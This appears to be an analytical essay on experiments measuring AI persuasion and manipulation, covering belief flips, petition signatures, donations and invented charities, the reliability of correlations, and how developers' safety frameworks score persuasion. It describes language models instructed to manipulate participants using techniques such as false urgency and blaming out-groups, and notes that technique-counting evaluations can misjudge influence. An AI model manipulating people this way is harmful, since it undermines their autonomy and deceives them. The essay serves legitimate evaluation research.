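Based on the published counts, belief flips alone could account for about 4 of the 6.7 extra percentage points in signatures. If everyone who started on the persuader's side stayed there, about 69% of the card group and 77% of the manipulative AI group finished on that side. About 49% of the people on that side in the card group would then have signed. If the same share had signed in the AI group, signatures would have risen from 33.6% to 37.7%, compared with the actual figure of 40.3%.

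The finance and health commitments have a similar problem, and their definitions make it clearer. The adviser would discuss whatever portfolio or supplement the person had chosen, and the bonus would go into the person's own mix of funds. A participant could ignore the AI, choose the other fund and still count as making both commitments.

Asking for an adviser is especially hard to interpret. The AI may have made someone enthusiastic enough to invest real savings. Equally, they may have distrusted the AI and wanted a professional opinion, which would be a sensible defence against manipulation.

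Investing the bonus is also ambiguous. A £1 stake could grow to £2, stay at £1 or fall to 50p. If those results were equally likely, investing would return about £1.17 on average, so it could be a reasonable choice for someone who had chosen either fund. The AI's effect on this outcome could come from greater confidence in investing generally.

Researchers could remove most of this ambiguity by showing everyone both petitions in random order and counting the signatures on each. A persuader's effect would be the rise in signatures for its own side minus any rise for the other. The petition study in Britain avoids the problem because every AI argued for signing and everyone saw the petition it argued for.

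### Invented charities, funds and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues invented the organisations that asked for donations. In the British experiment on taxing private school fees, supporters of the tax could give to the "Foundation for Equitable Education" and opponents to the "Alliance for Educational Choice". The researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the organisations, and told them in a debrief at the end what was fictitious.

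An invented charity has no reputation that could affect the results, both sides of a debate can be given similar charities, and no money goes to a cause because a machine manipulated someone. As long as participants believe the charity exists, giving up part of a £3 bonus feels like a cost. But people may be reluctant to give to a group they have never heard of, and some may suspect that it doesn't exist. Either would make the AI's influence on donations harder to detect. In the British study, people could give to organisations such as Save the Children, which they probably already knew.

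The use of invented funds and supplements also affects the belief outcomes. Participants had first seen these products only minutes earlier and had little reason to defend their first choice, whereas many would have had opinions on facial recognition or private schools for years. Comparing finance with policy therefore also means comparing new preferences with old ones, and the result may be weak evidence of whether people are generally easier to manipulate about money than about politics.

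### More manipulation, much the same results

The study also measured how often the AI used eight manipulative techniques, including false urgency, blaming an out-group and making people doubt their own perceptions. A second language model checked the policy conversations and found at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

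Despite that more than threefold difference, the two versions did about equally well on all four policy outcomes. Using manipulative techniques more often evidently isn't enough to change more minds. A safety test that only counted such techniques would score the two versions very differently, although they influenced people about equally.

Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt had fewer belief changes, while those that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources had more. No individual technique had a clear link with either commitment. This resembles the petition study, where information predicted attitudes but not signatures. The evidence here is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign individual techniques.

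Errors in the automatic labels may also have hidden some links, because such errors tend to weaken correlations. The second model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

### More commitments in India

Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to make both kinds of commitment on health and on public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs on either subject. If Akbulut and colleagues had scored only belief strengthening, participants in India would have looked the hardest to influence on these subjects, when their commitments suggested the opposite.

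However, these comparisons combine everyone in each country, including the people who read cards, so they show that Indian participants agreed to more requests overall, not that the AI influenced them more. People recruited in India may have been more willing to agree to any request from a researcher, or more interested in seeing a health adviser. The bonus also differed, at ₹180 in India, £3 in Britain and $3 in the United States, so giving some of it up may not have felt equally costly.

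To find out whether the AI influenced behaviour more in India, the researchers would have to compare the AI group with the card group in each country, then compare those effects across countries. If the commitment rate were 20 percentage points higher in India in both groups, for example, the AI would have had the same effect there as elsewhere.

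## Whether the scores point to one capability or several

If AI persuasion is a single capability, the persuader that changes the most minds should also bring in the most signatures and donations. In the petition study, which compared AIs with one another, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between effects on support and effects on signing. In the study comparing AI with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI ahead on both attitudes and donations. These results seem to disagree, but both could be right because the studies made different comparisons.

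### Models, prompts and humans

A safety tester who ranks models needs to know whether the model that changes attitudes most also gets the most people to act. A campaign that already has a model needs to know whether one prompt is best for both. A charity may only want to know whether AI would do better than its canvassers. If persuasion is one capability, attitude and action scores should agree in all three comparisons. If it is several, the scores could agree for models and disagree for prompts, as in this invented example.

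| Condition | Effect on attitude (points) | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, told to give facts | 6 | 4 |
| Weaker model, told to help people plan | 2 | 8 |
| Stronger model, told to give facts | 10 | 8 |
| Stronger model, told to help people plan | 6 | 12 |

The stronger model does better on both outcomes with either prompt. The facts prompt does better on attitudes but worse on signing, regardless of the model. The correlation between the two outcomes across the four conditions is exactly zero, so the correlation alone doesn't show either pattern.

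The fifteen conditions in the first petition experiment could hide a mixture like this, because they combine five models with three kinds of instruction. In the second experiment, each of the eight strategies' effects is averaged over four models. This largely cancels out differences between models, so that correlation mainly reflects differences between prompts. Neither number shows whether a model that is better at changing attitudes is also better at getting signatures. A correlation across models would be hard to interpret anyway, because to be statistically significant it would have to exceed 0.88 with five models and 0.95 with four.

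A correlation across persuadees wouldn't show which persuader to choose. The people whose support rises most may also be the most likely to sign simply because some people are more agreeable than others, and that could be true whoever the persuader was.

King reports that in Google DeepMind's manipulation study, success on one topic did not predict success on another. But the study tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't show whether different models would rank the same way on different outcomes. Some outcomes did rise and fall together across topics. For each of six combinations of topic and instructions, Akbulut and colleagues published one odds ratio for belief flips and one for monetary commitments. The correlation between the two sets is 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.57 between belief flips and in-principle commitments.

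The 0.98 correlation is poor evidence for a single capability. Most of it comes from the contrast between finance, where the AI did well on both outcomes, and health, where it did badly on both. The health cards the AI was compared against were unusually persuasive, which could make it look weak on every outcome and produce a high correlation even if its abilities were unrelated.

### How much the null correlations rule out

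The correlations in the petition study were 0.05 across fifteen conditions and 0.18 across eight. A standard way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r across n conditions is Fisher's method, which first converts r to a quantity z whose chance error is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For r = 0.05, z is also 0.05 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √12, or 0.29. The interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to a correlation between −0.47 and 0.55. The same formula gives each experiment's power, its chance of a statistically significant result for a given true correlation.

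| Experiment | Correlation | 95% interval | Power if the true correlation is 0.5 | Power if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen conditions | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 48% | 97% |
| Eight strategies | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 23% | 69% |

A correlation of 0.5 would be useful to anyone choosing between prompts, but each experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 29 conditions, calculated as ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.549)² + 3, where 0.549 is the z value for a correlation of 0.5.

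Pooling the two experiments gives a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. This interval is still too narrow, because Fisher's method treats the fifteen conditions as independent when they share five models and three kinds of instruction. Sharing a control group doesn't affect the correlation, because if that group happened to sign unusually often, every condition's effect would fall by the same amount.

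### Noise and small differences

The intervals above apply to the correlation between measured effects, each of which contains chance error. Error in either outcome pulls a correlation towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation:

expected correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of outcome 1 × reliability of outcome 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between conditions that comes from real differences rather than chance. If half of the variation in each outcome came from chance, a perfect correlation between the outcomes would appear as 0.5.

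The published results allow a rough estimate of how reliable the effects on signing were. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the eight strategies differed and got a chi-squared value of 22.42. If the strategies had all been equally effective, the expected value would have been 7. So about 31% of the variation between the strategies' measured effects (7 ÷ 22.42) was chance, and the reliability was about 0.69.

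There is indirect evidence that the effects on support were measured reliably. They had a correlation of 0.85 with how much people said they had learned. Noise in the effects on support would have lowered that correlation, so their reliability should be at least 0.85², or 0.72, if the errors in the two measures are independent. The same people gave both ratings, so the errors may be related and the true reliability could be lower.

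With these reliabilities, a perfect correlation between the strategies' true effects on support and on signing would appear as √(0.69 × 0.72), or about 0.70. The interval for the eight strategies extends to 0.79, so that experiment can't rule out a perfect correlation.

The first experiment had more conditions but about 430 people in each, compared with 1,000 per strategy in the second. If the real differences in signing were equally large in both experiments, the reliability of the effects on signing in the first was about 0.49. The same reasoning about learning gives a reliability of at least 0.76 for support. With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.9 between the effects on signing and support would appear as 0.55, the top of that experiment's interval.

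Part of the difficulty is that all the instructions worked about equally well at getting signatures. Suppose the chance error in each strategy's measured effect is 1.6 percentage points, roughly the level with 1,000 people. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability is 0.91, but if it is 1 point, the reliability is only 0.28. An experiment that included some much weaker persuaders, such as models from several years ago, would be more likely to find a link if one exists.

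Noise also means that 29 conditions wouldn't be enough. At the second experiment's reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35, which would take about 62 conditions to detect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had 19 models and more than 42,000 participants, so an experiment on this scale is possible. If it had also included a petition, it would have allowed a much better comparison across models than either petition experiment could.

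### Evidence that doesn't need a correlation

The simplest single-capability view, in which each effect is the persuader's strength times the outcome's sensitivity, fits the petition results badly. On average, the eight strategies raised support by 0.15 standardised units and signing by 19.7 percentage points, or about 131 points per unit of support. At that ratio, a strategy that raised support by 0.02 units should have raised signing by about 2.6 points, and one that raised support by 0.25 units should have raised signing by about 33. The actual effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Even if the true effect on support was 0.08 units and chance lowered the measured effect to 0.02, the predicted rise in signing would be only 10.5 points.

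The single-capability view can still fit the results if every conversation adds a fixed number of signatures by drawing attention to the cause and asking people to sign, and persuasive strength determines only the rest. But the fixed part would then have to account for most of the added signatures, so an attitude score would reflect only the smaller part of the AI's effect.

The results for the information prompt are better evidence for separate capabilities, because they come from directly comparing large random groups. In the first experiment, the prompt nearly tripled the effect on support but did about 1 percentage point worse on signing than randomly chosen prompts. About 2,100 people received each kind of instruction, so the difference on signing has a margin of error of about 3 points. The information prompt could therefore have been about 2 points ahead on signing, but that would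 still be far smaller than its lead on support. In the second experiment, it did about 4 points worse on signing than the other seven strategies combined, with a margin of error of up to 3.3 points.

Even this result may not show that changing opinions and prompting action are separate abilities. A model that spends a seven-minute conversation on statistics has less time to ask for a signature or agree on when the person will sign. The model could be using the same ability in both cases, with the prompt determining what it uses that ability for. Researchers could test this by having the model give the same facts in every conversation and end half of them with the same request to sign. If the facts still brought no extra signatures when followed by a strong request, lack of time wouldn't be the explanation.

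Support rose mainly among non-supporters, while signing rose mainly among supporters. The problems with the correlations don't undermine this finding either, because it is based on thousands of people instead of a handful of conditions. A single ability could still produce that split. A further analysis could help by checking whether the conditions that raised non-supporters' ratings most also got the most signatures from supporters.

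### AI's lead over the canvassers

The best argument for a single capability is that AI beats people on very different outcomes. It did better than the canvassers at changing attitudes and at raising money for Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues also report more belief flips, with 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In other studies, AI beat paid human persuaders in a quiz, and its social media posts attracted more donations than posts by human writers.

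This agreement is only limited evidence that the two outcomes measure one capability. Two persuaders would rank in the same order on two unrelated outcomes half the time by chance. AI and humans also differ in speed, message length and knowledge, and one of these advantages might help with attitudes while another helps with donations. Similarly, a professional athlete will beat an office worker at both sprinting and javelin, even though the fastest professional sprinters are rarely the best throwers.

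Comparing the size of AI's lead across outcomes is a stricter test. If each effect is the persuader's strength multiplied by the outcome's sensitivity, dividing AI's effect by the canvassers' effect cancels the sensitivity, so the ratio should be the same for every outcome.

| Outcome | Canvassers' effect | AI's effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude rating | 6.9 points | 12.8 points | 1.9 |
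| Donation from a £1 bonus | 6.6p | 21.3p | 3.2 |

The ratio for donations is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could be as small as 1.5p. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives roughly 2.1 to 11.5. The interval for attitudes is narrower, roughly 1.5 to 2.3. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the ratios.

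The choice of model might explain it, though. The attitude figure is an average over several AI models, while the donation experiment used only Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently performed best in the earlier studies. If Claude moved attitudes by 14.5 points, its ratio for attitudes would be 2.1, within the range for donations.

The prompt differed as well. For attitudes, the researchers told the models to supply information about the policy. For donations, they told Claude to explain what individual gifts achieve, because the petition study had suggested that this could move people to act. The comparison therefore shows that AI can beat canvassers on both outcomes when researchers choose a suitable prompt for each. To find out whether the AI that was best at changing attitudes would also have raised the most money, researchers would need to use the attitude prompt in the donation experiment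 too.

One detail favours a general advantage. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm that had raised money for this charity. If persuasive skills were separate and improved with practice, the canvassers should have come closest to AI when asking for donations. Instead, they did relatively worse at fundraising than at arguing about policy. Typing may partly explain this, since it removes the eye contact and tone of voice that street fundraisers rely on, but the policy conversations were typed too.

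When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to a human debater's speed and message length, it lost its lead on attitudes, but they didn't test these limits with donations. Doing so could show whether AI's leads on attitudes and donations have the same source. If Claude raised no more than the canvassers under the same limits, the volume of text would be a likely common cause. If it still raised much more, something else must help AI with donations, such as its help with planning, which persuadees rated highly.

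### Decades of human-written messages

Research on human-written messages gives more support to the idea that one outcome can substitute for another. Many experiments in communication research compare two versions of a message, such as one that stresses the benefits of acting and one that stresses the disadvantages of not acting. O'Keefe (2013), in *The relative persuasiveness of different message types*, combined 29 meta-analyses with 2,062 effect sizes for 13 such choices between versions. He found that one version's advantage over the other was about the same whichever outcome the researchers measured.

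That finding concerns averages, and it could hold in a weak sense even if one outcome did not predict another. The average difference between two versions of a message is usually small, about 0.2 standardised units. If most differences are close to zero on every outcome, they will look similar across outcomes, even if the version that is slightly better for attitudes is often slightly worse for behaviour.

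O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, addressed prediction more directly. He drew on 317 studies of 22 message choices and compared effects on different outcomes within the same study, so that differences between samples would not be mistaken for differences between outcomes. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Effects on intentions predicted effects on behaviour especially well, and he recommends them as a convenient and accurate way to test messages in advance.

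The petition study cites this review to support its claim that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond. No correspondence is perfect, but the review's main conclusion points the other way and is based on far more studies than the AI result. A meta-analysis of health research, *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, also found that interventions which change attitudes are effective in changing behaviour. It is weaker evidence on this question, because even if interventions change both, the one that changes attitudes most may not be the one that changes behaviour most.

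The conflict with the AI experiments may be smaller than it appears. The correlations across AI conditions are too imprecise to rule out O'Keefe's conclusion, so the information prompt is the main result against it. O'Keefe also studied different ways of writing a message, whereas several of the AI strategies aren't mainly arguments for the cause. An AI that gets someone to say when and where they will sign the petition may not improve their opinion of it. Attitude ratings might therefore be a fair guide to which of two arguments will produce more action, but a poor guide to whether an argument will produce more action than a plan or a pledge.

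O'Keefe's recommendation to measure intentions hasn't been properly tested with AI. The petition study came close, because the researchers asked people whether they wanted to sign before sending those who were willing to the form. If stated intentions and completed forms ranked the strategies in the same order, AI researchers could measure intentions without collecting names and email addresses, even if attitude ratings couldn't be used this way.

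### How developers use the scores

AI developers have to decide what a set of persuasion results means for a model's release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, uses "critical capability levels" for abilities that could enable serious harm. King reported in March 2026 that the company had recently added an exploratory level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse in direct conversation to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

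King's description doesn't include a score at which a model reaches this level. The company used the same kind of experiment to test Gemini 3 Pro and published results in the model's safety framework report. Akbulut and colleagues later added figures on how often the model used manipulative techniques, along with detailed results by topic and country.

Those results are only indirect evidence about severe harm. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to participants, so Akbulut and colleagues measured small, simulated losses as an indicator of larger ones. They also counted every change in the intended direction, including changes by people persuaded by a sound argument. They therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy", even though the test is meant to assess manipulation.

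Giving the model a single rating also requires combining the outcomes. When the model was instructed to manipulate, its twelve odds ratios ranged from 1.04, for strengthening beliefs about health, to 4.76, for strengthening beliefs about finance. A rating based on the highest would treat the model as a strong manipulator, but that figure is high largely because the finance cards were weak, and the highest of twelve results is more likely than any single result to be alarming by chance. A rating based on the average could hide the fact that a model was dangerous on only one topic. King's conclusion that results don't carry over between fields is a good reason to keep the scores separate, with a threshold for each kind of harm.

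OpenAI has moved in the other direction. The original version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, gave each model a single grade for persuasion, from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework and chose to address it through usage rules and misuse investigations. Those measures can limit what users do with a model, but they don't require OpenAI to find out how persuasive it is.

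A single grade would be most useful if persuasion were a single capability, because a developer could then set it with a cheap attitude test. Otherwise, relying on attitude results could lead the developer to underestimate a model's effect on behavior. In the petition results, a developer who chose the prompt that earlier research had found best for changing attitudes would have measured a 16.2-point rise in signatures, about a third less than the 23.7-point rise the same models produced when they could combine all the strategies.
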